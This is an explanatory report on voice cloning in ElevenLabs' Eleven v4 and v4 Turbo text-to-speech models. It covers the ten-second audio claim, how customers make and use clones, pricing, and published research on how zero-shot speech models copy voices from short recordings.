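# Voice cloning from ten seconds of audio in ElevenLabs' Eleven v4

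## What ElevenLabs released and what it says about cloning

ElevenLabs released Eleven v4, a text-to-speech model, on 28 September 2026, together with a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo. Both models can imitate a particular person's voice, and press reports from the day after the launch said this requires ten seconds of recorded speech.

### Text-to-speech and voice clones

Text-to-speech providers offer ready-made voices, which are enough for many purposes, such as navigation systems or news sites that read their articles aloud. A voice clone is a stored representation of one real person's voice that lets a model speak any text in that voice, including sentences the person has never said. The user makes the clone from audio of the person, called the reference recording.

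ElevenLabs' customer page *Voice cloning* defines cloning as capturing a speaker's vocal characteristics and applying them to new speech. These characteristics include timbre (the quality that lets a listener tell apart two people singing the same note), cadence, accent and pronunciation. The page also stresses that cloning captures a representation of the voice, not a recording of it. Many older speech synthesisers joined up fragments that a speaker had recorded, which took hours of material. A cloning system instead picks up patterns, including the resonances of the vocal tract (formants) and the speaker's habits of rhythm and pitch (prosody), and generates new audio with the same patterns. This is why a ten-second recording can be useful, even though it holds only about 25 words of ordinary talk, too few to piece together into a speech.

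ElevenLabs sells two ways of cloning a voice. Instant Voice Cloning produces a usable clone within moments by giving the finished model a short reference recording as an extra input (conditioning), without any training. Professional Voice Cloning trains the model further on 30 minutes or more of the speaker's audio, which changes the model's parameters (fine-tuning). This takes longer and, according to ElevenLabs, gives a more faithful copy. ElevenLabs explicitly tells its customers that the two methods are not faster and slower versions of the same process. Since the professional method requires at least half an hour of audio, a claim about ten seconds can only concern the instant one.

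### The company

Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive of ElevenLabs, founded the company with Piotr Dabkowski. *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, an interview page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, traces the business back to a high-school friendship in Poland. ElevenLabs sold cloning from the start, releasing its first voice design and cloning product in January 2023. Another venture capital firm, a16z, was soon telling readers that they could clone their own voice from a 30-second clip.

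The company has since expanded well beyond speech. It sells ElevenAgents, a platform for building automated agents that talk or write to a business's customers, and a set of tools for making media. *ElevenCreative*, the product page for those tools, lists voiceovers, dubbing, music, sound effects, images and video. The company claims more than a million users there and displays names including Disney, Duolingo, Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom. Cloning is one product among these, and a customer can use a cloned voice to narrate an audiobook or an advertisement, or give it to an agent that answers the telephone. ElevenLabs designed v4 for all of these uses.

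### The launch of 28 September 2026

Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced two models in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. They put expressiveness first and support it with listening tests and a first place in an outside ranking. Eleven v4 is for content prepared in advance, such as narration and long dialogue, while Eleven v4 Turbo is for live conversation. They report that Turbo has a median inference latency (the time the model itself takes to respond) of about 100 milliseconds and a median of about 150 milliseconds until speech begins. They describe the inference latency as shorter than the average pause between two people talking. On their chart, competing systems take between 262 and 814 milliseconds. If the figures hold in ordinary use and the software that composes the replies keeps up, a voice on Turbo can take part in a conversation without a telltale delay.

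Both models are closed. Customers can use them in ElevenLabs' own products or call them from other software through its programming interface (API), but cannot download them.

Users of v4 can direct a performance by putting instructions in square brackets in the text, for instance for a laugh, a whisper, an angry delivery in a French accent, or the sound of a phone buzzing. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that the model follows such directions more accurately than earlier ones did, and that it can move between dramatic, tender, urgent and comic speech while keeping the speaker's identity. This is a strong claim to make about a clone, because ten seconds of calm speech give no example of how the person sounds when they shout or cry. The model has to work that out from what it learned about other people's voices, and the result still has to be recognisable as this person. Listeners have to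 judge whether it is, and a good test would include emotional speech as well as level reading.

In the announcement, Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that ElevenLabs built v4 on "an entirely new architecture" and that the model uses "a new method for capturing speakers’ identities". In the section on the architecture, they describe what the model can do, how fast it is and how users can steer it, but not the network's design, its size or the audio ElevenLabs trained it on. They give no technical detail about the new method either. Where they introduce it, they credit it with keeping a voice's distinctive qualities consistent through an agent's conversation, an audiobook or an advertisement, and with letting several speakers in one scene respond to each other while each still sounds like themselves.

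The new method may also explain the ten-second figure, but staying steady over a long stretch of output and needing little input are different properties, and a model could have either without the other. A clone made from an hour of audio might still drift away from its source halfway through a chapter, while another might stay steady but resemble the speaker only loosely throughout.

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that both models support more than 90 languages, and that a voice recorded in one of them speaks any other fluently, with a native accent, while still sounding like the same person. They add that the voice no longer drifts back towards its source accent during a passage. This implies that it did in earlier models, where a cloned English speaker might begin a paragraph of Spanish well but sound steadily more English by the end.

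ElevenLabs' definition of cloning counts accent among the things a clone captures, yet the company wants v4 to replace the speaker's accent with a native one in a foreign language. What remains of the speaker's identity must then be mostly timbre and manner. In most cases, nobody can compare the result with the speaker's real voice in that language. An English speaker who knows no Japanese has never produced native-sounding Japanese, so a listener can only judge whether the clone is plausibly the same person. If v4 works as claimed, a short recording in one language is enough to produce speech for audiences in dozens of others, and listeners can no longer rely on a foreign accent as a sign that something is wrong.

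### The ten-second figure

Two press reports of 29 September state, in nearly the same words, that Eleven v4 can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio. One is Rakt's *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes* (2026), on the French site Journal du Geek. The other is *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026), on the Turkish technology news site Webrazzi. ElevenLabs' own short launch notice refers to "improved voice cloning" without giving a number of seconds. A dated copy of the notice appears in Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements to developers.

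ElevenLabs' instructions to users do mention ten seconds, as the minimum total length of the samples uploaded in the app. The company advises a longer recording for a good clone. "Can clone a voice from ten seconds" is therefore accurate in the sense that the service accepts that little audio. Rakt's headline says that the AI *needs only* ten seconds, which can be read to mean that recording more adds little. That reading goes against ElevenLabs' advice to its customers.

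The investor a16z described what a user could do with a 30-second clip in ElevenLabs' early days. In a guide from before the launch of v4, the company told customers to provide around a minute of audio for an instant clone. The ten seconds in the app is a lower limit. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how much less audio v4 needs than earlier models. A lower minimum might reflect a better model, or only a decision to accept recordings that the company would previously have rejected. To measure the difference, one would have to clone the same speakers from the same recordings with an old model and v4, and compare how much audio each needs to reach a given likeness.

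ElevenLabs will make a clone from ten seconds of speech and says that its cloning has improved with v4. The ten-second minimum does not establish how good a clone made from that little audio is.

### Before and after the launch

Eleven v4 came out about seven months after the general release of its predecessor, Eleven v3. ElevenLabs first released v3 as an alpha, an early version for testing, in June 2025. ElevenLabs' *Changelog* (2025) announced on 20 August 2025 that developers could use v3 through the API, and the general release followed in February 2026.

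Older models remained available. When ElevenLabs introduced a live translation service on 19 October, it made v4 Turbo the default voice model but let customers switch to v3 or an even older model, according to notices collected by Releasebot. A clone made with ElevenLabs in late 2026 therefore may not have used v4, and findings about "ElevenLabs voices" from before 28 September concern other models.

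ElevenLabs appears to be taking the technology toward live translation. Customers of its translation service stream in speech, choose a target language and a voice, and receive the translation in that voice while the original speaker is still talking. At launch, only enterprise customers could use the service.

ElevenLabs brought Professional Voice Cloning to v4 in stages. At launch, a developer whose customer already had a professional clone could have v4 treat it as an instant one, which ElevenLabs recommended for speed or expressiveness. On 26 October the company added a setting called clone strength, a number from 0 to 1 that controls how closely a professional clone trained for v4 follows its training samples. The recommended value for most uses is 0. This is surprising for a product sold on fidelity, and it may mean that following the samples more closely makes the voice less expressive.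 On 2 November ElevenLabs opened professional training on v4 and v4 Turbo to every workspace, its term for a customer's account. For the first five weeks, instant cloning was the only method available to every customer on the new models.

Eleven v4 had been on sale for six weeks when ElevenLabs held its New York summit on 11 November. Murphy (2026), writing for the company in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, reports that Staniszewski previewed a service there that will let businesses fine-tune ElevenLabs' voice models, and certain open-source language models, for their own use. He promised it for "the coming months" and gave no date.

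Fine-tuning means two different things here. Professional Voice Cloning trains on one person's speech in order to sound like that person. In the version described at the summit, a business brings data from its live deployments, chooses the measures it cares about, such as customer satisfaction or reliability, and works with ElevenLabs' researchers to adjust the models accordingly. Staniszewski compared this to each company having its own setup for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being scored on its results. Murphy's account includes nothing about a closer likeness to a given speaker or a shorter reference recording. A business might use the service to make a cloned voice more effective, for example at calming angry callers, but the ten-second clone does not depend on it.

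## How a user makes a clone

Making an instant clone takes a few minutes and no technical skill. According to ElevenLabs' user guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, the user uploads or records audio in the web app. The user then names and labels the voice, confirms having the right and the consent to clone it, and clicks a button to save it. ElevenLabs describes no check at this step on whether the confirmation is true.

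The instant method involves no training, so the voice is ready within seconds and appears in the user's dashboard under My Voices. The same voice works with several models, and the user chooses one when generating speech. Someone who wants the new technology has to select Eleven v4 or v4 Turbo.

ElevenLabs recommends v4 for expressive narration, but it still recommends an older model, Multilingual v2, for the most stable output over long texts. This is partly at odds with its *Models* reference page, where the company says v4 reliably preserves the speaker across long texts. An audiobook narrator would benefit from trying a chapter on both models.

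Developers can skip the web app. They create an API key (a secret string that identifies their account), install ElevenLabs' software library for Python or TypeScript, and send a request containing the text, the voice's ID, the model's ID and the audio format they want. The model IDs are `eleven_v4` and `eleven_v4_turbo`. The developer's program receives audio that it can save as an MP3 file. ElevenLabs publishes an example that does all this in fewer than twenty lines of code. The example uses a ready-made voice called George, and a developer only has to change the voice ID to use a clone instead.

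The documentation is less clear about which part of the API to use. The example sends v4 a request through the standard text-to-speech interface, but ElevenLabs' model reference lists v4 under Text to Dialogue, an interface built for scenes with several speakers. It lists Turbo under a version of Text to Dialogue that keeps the connection open so that text and audio can flow continuously.

### How much audio to provide

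In the app, each uploaded file must last at least five seconds, and all the files together at least ten. ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of clear audio for a good clone. It discourages recordings of more than three minutes, because the extra audio brings little improvement and can make the clone worse.

A likely reason for that upper limit is that people rarely speak in the same way for ten minutes. A longer recording tends to contain more changes of mood, pace and distance from the microphone, and ElevenLabs warns that such changes make the results less predictable. Machine learning systems usually get better when trained on more data, but making an instant clone doesn't involve training the model on the recording.

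ElevenLabs doesn't treat its figures as strict rules. It reports that some users have had excellent results from 30 seconds of audio, while others have had worse results from ten minutes. These are anecdotes, and ElevenLabs doesn't say which model was used, but they fit its general view that recording quality matters more than length. The number of files doesn't matter, only their total duration.

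ElevenLabs makes a bolder claim on its product page, *AI voice cloning from a few seconds of audio*, where it promises a lifelike voice from "just a 10-second recording". Further down the page, in a comparison of the two cloning methods, it asks for one to five minutes. Ten seconds is a sixth of the shortest length that the user guide recommends, and five minutes is well past the point where more audio can do harm.

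It is unclear how far ElevenLabs has reconsidered this advice for v4. In the user guide, it still tells customers they can clone a voice in any language supported by Flash v2.5 (32 languages) and Multilingual v2 (29 languages). On the product page, it gives the number of languages a clone can speak as "32+" in one place and "90+" in another. However, it has updated its answer about the languages of professional clones to refer to v4.

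ElevenLabs doesn't specify which model its recommendation of one to two minutes applies to, and the figure is close to the "around a minute" it advised before v4 came out. The new model may need about as much audio as its predecessors to make a good clone. It is also quite plausible that nobody has updated the passage yet, because references to older models remain.

### What to record

Nearly all of the recording advice follows from the fact that the model reproduces whatever is in the audio. ElevenLabs lists the speaker's pace, inflection, accent and breathing, as well as background noise and mouth clicks. Its general introduction to cloning adds stutters, the length of pauses and filler sounds such as "uhm". A speaker who reads in a slow monotone gets a slow, monotonous clone. The model cannot reliably separate a speaker's usual voice from the effects of tiredness or room echo.

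The speaker should perform the way the clone is supposed to sound. ElevenLabs advises choosing a script that suits the intended tone and keeping the same accent and manner throughout, whether animated or subdued. If the manner changes halfway, the model can become unstable because it has no single performance to copy. The recording should have only one speaker and no long silences.

ElevenLabs gives much the same technical advice that podcasters get. It recommends recording in a room with little echo, and suggests a closet or a "blanket fort" for people without a vocal booth. The speaker should sit about 20 centimetres from the microphone, with a filter in between to soften bursts of air. ElevenLabs considers a microphone costing $150 to $300 good enough for most voice work. For instant clones, it recommends an average level between −23 and −18 decibels, with peaks at −3, relative to the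 loudest signal a digital file can hold, which keeps the voice clearly audible without distortion.

ElevenLabs recommends uploading MP3 files at 192 kilobits per second or above. It says that uncompressed files usually don't improve the clone and can cause upload problems.

A steady tone is easier to keep for ten seconds than for two minutes. But a cough or a slammed door takes up a much larger share of the shorter recording, and the model has less clean speech to offset it.

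An instant clone relies on what the model learned about voices in training, so ElevenLabs warns that even a careful recording may not produce a good clone of a very unusual voice or an accent that was rare in the training data. It directs these users to Professional Voice Cloning. It also discourages cloning someone who is speaking a language the model does not support, because the clone may pick up the person's tone but will not be able to speak that language.

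ElevenLabs offers no way to change a finished clone's accent or tone, so a user who dislikes the result has to change the audio samples and make a new clone. Small changes in the samples can make a large difference to how the clone sounds. Even two clones made from identical audio will sound slightly different.

### Putting the clone to work

Once the voice is saved, the user types text and the model speaks it. On v4 the user can add directions in square brackets. A clone made from a subdued recording will tend to sound subdued, but the user can still use a direction to ask for one excited line without recording anything new. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that custom pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which are useful for surnames and the names of medicines, are more reliable than before.

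Scripts written for older models may need editing. Many contain break tags, markup that inserts a pause of a set length. According to ElevenLabs' *Best practices*, neither v4 nor v3 supports them, so users have to control pauses through how they write the text and its directions.

Users can also adjust how closely the output follows the clone. Scenario, a separate company that offers ElevenLabs' models through its own service, documents two such settings for v4, stability and similarity, each running from 0 to 1. Higher stability makes the voice steadier but less varied and expressive. Higher similarity brings the output closer to the original voice but can amplify audible flaws, according to Scenario's *ElevenLabs*, which is another reason to start with a clean recording. On Scenario, v4 lacks v3's settings for speaking speed and for exaggerating the speaker's style.

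To make the cloned voice speak another language, the user writes the text in that language. The same voice can speak 32 languages with the Flash v2.5 model and more than 90 with v4 or Turbo.

A clone can also hold conversations. In ElevenAgents, the customer combines the voice with speech recognition, a language model and software that controls when the agent talks and when it listens. Customers can attach their own documents for the agent to answer from, put it on a website, or connect it to a telephone number, where it can take calls and place many at once. ElevenLabs recommends v4 Turbo for agents. Turbo is more expressive than the older Flash v2.5 and supports more languages, but ElevenLabs now gives both models the same median latency of about 100 milliseconds. Callers will wait longer than that, because the figure excludes delays in the network and in the customer's own software.

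Users cannot download a clone or export it as a file, but other services can generate speech with it through the API if the user gives them a key. Users can save the speech they generate and use it like any other sound file. ElevenLabs advises keeping the original recordings in case the user wants to recreate the clone later.

### Professional clones on v4

Professional clones had a slow start on v4, as they did on v3. When ElevenLabs previewed v3 in 2025, it warned in *What are Eleven v3 Audio Tags* that professional clones might sound worse than on earlier models, and suggested instant clones for anyone who needed v3's new features. ElevenLabs now says that professional clones support every language in the v4 family.

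Professional clones work on v4, but perhaps not automatically. ElevenLabs says it automatically trains a new professional clone on Flash v2.5, Turbo v2.5 and Multilingual v2. Unless that list is out of date, the user has to find the voice in the dashboard and click on v4 to start the training. This usually takes three to six hours, and up to a day when many other voices are waiting.

### Plans and prices

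ElevenLabs charges for generated speech by the character, and its documentation equates 10,000 characters with about ten minutes of audio. At the launch price of $22 per million characters, those ten minutes cost $0.22. ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* now lists v4 at $0.08 per 1,000 characters, so the same ten minutes cost $0.80, or $0.40 on v4 Turbo.

Customers can prepay a balance or subscribe monthly. The table lists fees and v4 allowances from the price list and voice slots from the product page. Each slot holds one custom voice in the account.

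| Plan | Monthly fee | v4 characters included | Slots for custom voices | Professional clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10,000 | 3 | none |
| Starter | $6 | 75,000 | 10 | none |
| Creator | $22 | 275,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Pro | $99 | 1,238,000 | 160 | 1 |

Of the two larger plans, Scale ($299) allows three professional clones and Business ($990) allows ten. Every paid plan's character allowance is its fee divided by the standard price, so $6 at $0.08 per 1,000 characters buys 75,000 characters. Larger plans therefore give no discount on v4 speech, but they allow more voices and, from Creator upwards, professional cloning.

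ElevenLabs lists 30,000 credits a month for Starter customers on its product page, and elsewhere it prices speech at one credit per character. That would be 30,000 characters a month, not 75,000. Either the web app and the API have different allowances or one of the pages is out of date.

The cheapest plan for professional cloning is Creator. The cheapest option for instant cloning is less clear. Free accounts have three voice slots, but these can presumably also hold voices generated from a written description, so they don't prove that free users can clone. ElevenLabs also promises pay-as-you-go customers access to all its products, but that can't be literally true because professional cloning requires a subscription. The cheapest subscription is Starter, which costs $1 for the first month and $6 a month after that.

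ElevenLabs originally limited a single v4 request to 10,000 characters. It later raised the limit in its documentation to 100,000 characters, or about 100 minutes of speech, although the model reference still has the old figure. A 100,000-character request costs $8 at the current price.

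## How a model copies a voice from a short recording

To make an instant clone, the model receives the text and the ten-second recording together and produces speech that fits both. ElevenLabs calls the recording "a conditioning signal at inference time". Inference is the stage at which a trained model generates output. The model gets no further training, so its parameters, the numbers it learned during its original training, stay the same, and the next customer uses the same model with a different recording.

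Professional Voice Cloning does change the model's parameters. The training program compares the model's predictions with the speaker's real audio, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Habits that only show over half an hour of speech can then become part of the model. According to ElevenLabs, this makes professional clones more consistent across styles of speech and better at conveying emotion, while an instant clone can only be as good as its reference recording.

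A company that sells Turkish text-to-speech has compared instant and fine-tuned cloning on its own model. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) cloned four speakers both ways and had a program score how much each clone sounded like a separate real recording of the speaker, with 1 as the maximum. The instant clones scored 0.651 and the fine-tuned ones 0.770. The fine-tuning trained a small add-on to the model for about two minutes, using between one and five minutes of speech in the standard process. In one case, 580 seconds of audio gave a lower score (0.68) than 78 seconds (0.72). At least on this model, much of the gain in likeness doesn't require half an hour of audio. The longer recordings that ElevenLabs asks for may help more with emotional range, which the score doesn't measure.

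### Speaker embeddings

ElevenLabs has not disclosed the architecture of v4. Other developers have published theirs, and v4 may be related to one or more of them.

In one common design, a separate neural network called an encoder turns the reference recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. The list is the same length whether the recording lasts three seconds or three minutes. Developers have often trained such encoders to tell speakers apart, which means producing similar lists for two recordings of the same person even if the words differ. The encoder therefore learns to discard the words and keep what is stable about the voice.

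The text-to-speech model takes the embedding as an input alongside the text. During training, it learns what kind of speech goes with what kind of embedding from thousands of speakers. A new speaker's embedding usually resembles those of some speakers in the training data, so the model can produce a matching voice without having trained on that person.

The embedding is much smaller than the recording. The one that *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes has 192 numbers, whereas ten seconds of audio at a common sampling rate contain 240,000 measurements of the sound wave. Much of the lost information, such as the words, is irrelevant, but some of it may be part of how the person talks. An encoder trained to tell speakers apart may discard details that don't help with that task, even if listeners would miss them in a clone. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) addresses this by training the encoder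 jointly with the speech generator, so that the embedding contains the information the generator uses.

### Audio codes and VALL-E

The other main design generates speech the way a chatbot generates text, by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft model that works this way. VALL-E could use a three-second recording to imitate a speaker who wasn't in its training data.

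To predict the next piece of audio, the system first has to cut audio into pieces. VALL-E does this with a neural codec, a program originally built to compress sound for transmission. The codec divides each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a table of 1,024 entries. The first code gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each further code corrects some of the remaining error. Ten seconds of speech become 750 frames, or 6,000 codes. The codec can turn these back into audio in which the speaker is still recognisable.

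VALL-E models the probability

p(audio codes | text, reference codes),

which is the probability of a particular sequence of codes for the new speech, given the text to speak and the codes of the reference recording. There are far too many possible sequences to consider each one, so the model breaks the problem into steps. If x is the text, r the reference codes and c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on are the new codes, then

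p(c₁, c₂, c₃, … | x, r) = p(c₁ | x, r) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, r) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂, x, r) × …

Each new code depends on the text, the reference recording and the new codes generated before it. VALL-E generates the first code of each frame this way and uses a second network for the other seven.

Suppose the reference is ten seconds of a woman describing her garden, and the user wants her voice to say "The train leaves at nine." The codec turns the recording into 750 frames. The system then converts a transcript of the recording, followed by the new sentence, into phonemes (the individual sounds of speech). The first network receives these phonemes, along with the first code of each reference frame. The recording covers the garden description, so the next sound is the "th" of "The". The network assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible codes, and the program draws one at random according to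 these probabilities. It adds that code to the sequence and repeats the process. If the sentence takes 1.6 seconds to say, this happens about 120 times before the network predicts that the speech has ended.

The second network then fills in the remaining seven codes of every frame, one level at a time, using all eight levels of the reference. Finally, the codec converts the new frames into sound. Because of the random draws, a second run with the same text and recording will differ in pace or emphasis.

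VALL-E learned to copy voices without special training, by predicting the next code in 10-to-20-second stretches of English audiobook recordings. The recordings totaled 60,000 hours and had about 7,000 speakers. The speaker and the room almost always stay the same within a stretch, so a good prediction continues in the same voice. At generation time, the reference serves as the beginning of the recording.

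To test how much the reference contributes, Wang and colleagues withheld its codes from the first network. The similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the proportion of wrong words stayed at 5.9%. The clone therefore gets its words from the text and almost all of its resemblance to the speaker from the reference. With a three-second reference, VALL-E scored 0.580 in the main test, compared with 0.337 for the best earlier system and 0.754 for two real recordings of the same person.

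VALL-E also sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a successor that generated codes more stably and matched human recordings on two standard collections of read speech.

### Current models

Predicting audio codes remains a mainstream method. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines discrete audio codes, next-code prediction and training on a very large scale. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents an open-weight model from Alibaba that was trained on over 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, more than 80 times as much as VALL-E. Its codec uses 12.5 frames a second with 16 codes each, so ten seconds of speech take up 2,000 codes, a third of VALL-E's 6,000.

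Qwen3-TTS offers both designs. Users can condition the model on a speaker embedding alone, or give it a recording and its transcript to continue. The Qwen Team says continuation preserves prosody better, which makes sense because the model has the recording's rhythm and melody to work from.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of both methods on audiobooks, meetings, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic radio, found the opposite. Clones made from an embedding came closer to the real speaker's timing on all four. Continuation reproduced the sound of the voice better when the reference was clean, scoring 80.2 out of 100 on audiobooks, compared with 61.5 for the embedding. The two methods' overall averages were nearly equal.

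Continuation also depends on an accurate transcript. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the transcript of a short reference, Qwen3-TTS often repeated, skipped or added words. This happened in 65% of cases when the transcript had three words, but in fewer than 20% when it had more than eight. Ten seconds of speech usually contains enough words to keep that risk low. Long references can also cause errors on some models. Saygili and colleagues first used continuation for their customers' clones and found that, with 20 seconds or more of reference audio, the model skipped about half of every text. After they switched to conditioning on the audio without a transcript, skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7% across all their test references, and the likeness stayed the same on clean ones.

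Many systems combine these designs. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) explains that CosyVoice2 uses codes that preserve the words well but may lose the speaker's timbre. A language model continues the reference's codes to copy the speaking style, and a second stage adds the timbre from a speaker embedding. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), by Ma, Chen and colleagues, the speech generator itself compresses the reference and its transcript into eight lists of numbers, which it uses alongside an ordinary speaker embedding. Saygili and colleagues' model predicts continuous values instead of discrete codes.

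ElevenLabs' descriptions of its cloning fit more than one of these designs. The company says that the system encodes patterns from the audio "into parameters that guide speech synthesis", which sounds like an embedding. It also says that the model uses the recording as a live reference while generating speech, which sounds more like continuation. A remark that clones sound like the speaker "through the lens of the model's voice codec" suggests that at least some ElevenLabs models use a codec. None of this is specific to v4. Users don't have to supply a transcript, but the system could still use continuation if the service transcribes the recording automatically. The new way of capturing voices that Staniszewski and Dabkowski announced for v4 could be a better encoder, a better way of using the raw recording, or something that nobody outside the company has described.

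### What ten seconds contain

Ten seconds of ordinary talk contains about 25 words, or perhaps a hundred speech sounds. Timbre affects all of them, and the speaker's usual pitch and broad accent show up within a sentence or two. Listeners notice these traits first, so a clone can sound convincing immediately.

Other features of a voice may not occur in the recording at all. English has about forty speech sounds, and a short recording can easily miss a rare one, such as the consonant in the middle of "measure". Ten seconds of speech usually won't include laughter or anger either. A speaker's rhythm takes many sentences to identify, because a single pause before an important word might be a habit or an accident.

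The model fills these gaps with what it learned from other speakers. If most people with a similar timbre and accent pronounce a missing sound a certain way, the clone probably will too. ElevenLabs calls this "an educated guess". The guess is probably good for vowels and consonants, which speakers with the same accent largely share, and poor for a laugh, which can be very individual.

A short recording can also give the clone a pace or pitch that isn't typical of the speaker. Ma and colleagues used recordings of the same people reading the same passage normally, fast, slowly and in a high voice. They kept the ordinary speaker embedding fixed and varied only the recording that the generator compressed. Fast references made new sentences 7.0% shorter than normal ones did, slow references made them 13.4% longer, and high-pitched references raised the pitch by six semitones, or half an octave.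 This is useful if the user wants that delivery, but if the speaker happened to be in a hurry, the clone will sound hurried too. Two minutes of audio would be more likely to include the person's normal pace.

### How likeness changes with the length of the recording

Ma and colleagues also tested how the length of the recording affects the clone. For each of 30 speakers, they cut excerpts of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from the start of one recording. They used each excerpt to generate speech from the same four texts, then scored how similar the results were to a different real recording of the speaker. The average similarity rose from 0.378 at 3 seconds to 0.448 at 6, 0.518 at 12 and 0.569 at 24. Of the 30 clones, 28 scored higher at 12 seconds than at 3, and all of them scored higher at 24 seconds than at 3.

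Each doubling of the recording's length added between 0.05 and 0.07 to the score. If the curve is smooth, a ten-second recording would score about 0.50, well above the three-second result but below the 24-second one. The experiment probably understates the effect of length, because the model also received an ordinary speaker embedding, which Ma and colleagues always computed from the full 24 seconds. A user with only three seconds of audio couldn't compute the embedding from a longer recording.

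Wang and colleagues found a similar rise for VALL-E with 108 speakers. But they scored each clone against the reference recording itself, and a longer reference seems to make a high score easier to get. Real recordings of the same speakers also scored higher against longer references, rising from 0.546 at 3 seconds to 0.620 at 10. The gap between the clones and real speech therefore narrowed only from 0.164 to 0.136, much less than the clones' scores rose.

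With other models, the likeness levels off much sooner. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated clones made from 6 and 8 seconds of audio almost equally. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports a plateau at about 4 seconds. With Alania-2, the likeness improved up to 20 or 30 seconds, but the model broke down with longer recordings. With a one-minute reference, nearly half the characters in a transcript of its speech were wrong.

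| Model | Length of reference | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | 3 / 5 / 10 seconds | 0.382 / 0.423 / 0.484 |
| RSE-TTS | 3 / 6 / 12 / 24 seconds | 0.378 / 0.448 / 0.518 / 0.569 |
| Alania-2 | 5 / 20–30 seconds | 0.56 / 0.64–0.67 |
| MambaVoiceCloning | 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 seconds | 3.87 / 3.94 / 4.02 / 4.03 (listeners' ratings) |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the researchers used different speakers and scoring methods. Within each row, more audio helps, but the point at which it stops helping depends on how much detail the model can take from a recording and presumably on the lengths it trained with. ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes, which suggests that its models can use more audio than any of these, though the company hasn't published data on how v4's results change with recording length.

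*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found that longer reference recordings had no consistent effect. Some speakers' clones got worse and others got slightly better. The researchers had made many of the long recordings by joining short clips, and they suspected that the unnatural joins had distorted the results. They recommend a clean, continuous recording, which is slightly at odds with ElevenLabs' advice that only the total duration matters and not the number of files. With just ten seconds of audio, one unbroken passage seems the safer choice.

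The part of the recording the user picks may also matter. When Saygili and colleagues chose the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording instead of the first 20, similarity rose from 0.637 to 0.672. This is weak evidence, because they warn against reading much into differences below 0.05.

### Hard cases

ElevenLabs warns that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when it has to express strong emotion. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that with Qwen3-TTS, flat reference recordings tended to produce flat speech even when the text called for strong feeling. With the same model, text and speaker, listeners preferred the version made from an expressive reference in 75.7% of comparisons and the one made from a flat reference in 19.2%.

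Hu and colleagues then trained the model further to take its delivery from the text. In the last of three stages, they gave the model a flat reference recording and trained it to match the predictions it made from an expressive one. Its score on a benchmark of emotional speech rose from 18.5 to 81.2. But similarity to the reference speaker fell from 0.72 to 0.59 in English, and listeners' ratings of the likeness fell from 4.00 to 3.80 out of 5.

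Some of that loss may be an artefact of the measurement, because real people also sound less like their calm selves when they shout. *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026) tested for this by comparing emotional output with real recordings of the same speaker in the same emotion. CosyVoice2 was the most similar system when compared with neutral speech, but the least similar when compared with emotional speech. It had scored well on the usual measure partly because its output wasn't very emotional. This is a good reason to distrust scores against a calm sample, but it doesn't fully explain the result of Hu and colleagues, since their listeners also noticed a decline.

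If v4 produces a convincing angry line from a calm sample, it is combining the speaker's timbre with an angry delivery learned largely from recordings of other people. Someone who has heard the speaker angry might notice the difference, but a stranger would have nothing to compare it with.

Background noise in a phone recording is a problem because a model that continues a recording tends to reproduce the noise along with the voice. VALL-E reproduced the echo of the room, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the variety of acoustic conditions in its training data. Traditional telephone lines also remove the higher frequencies of the voice, so the model has to fill those in from other speakers as well.

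Background noise can make a clone skip words as well as sound noisy. When the background was 12 decibels quieter than the speech, Alania-2 skipped between 29% and 49% of the words. In the tests by Baroudi and colleagues, continuation lost its advantage on air-traffic radio, scoring 31.6 for the sound of the voice, compared with 34.4 for the embedding. Speech from every system they tested was hard to understand on this material, though the jargon may have contributed.

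Removing noise from the recording before cloning helps only in part. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) found that it improved the sound quality of two models' output but made the voice less similar to the speaker's. This is probably because noise removal also removes some of the voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* reports that cleaning helps with noisy or amateur recordings but can slightly harm studio ones. ElevenLabs suggests using a noise remover only if necessary.

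A model can accurately fill in what a short recording leaves out only if it has learned from similar speakers, so uncommon accents are harder to copy. Listeners rated VALL-E's copies of audiobook readers 4.38 out of 5 for likeness, close to the 4.5 they gave real recordings. On a collection with more varied accents, the copies scored 3.81 and the real recordings 4.29. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too few accented speakers in the training data.

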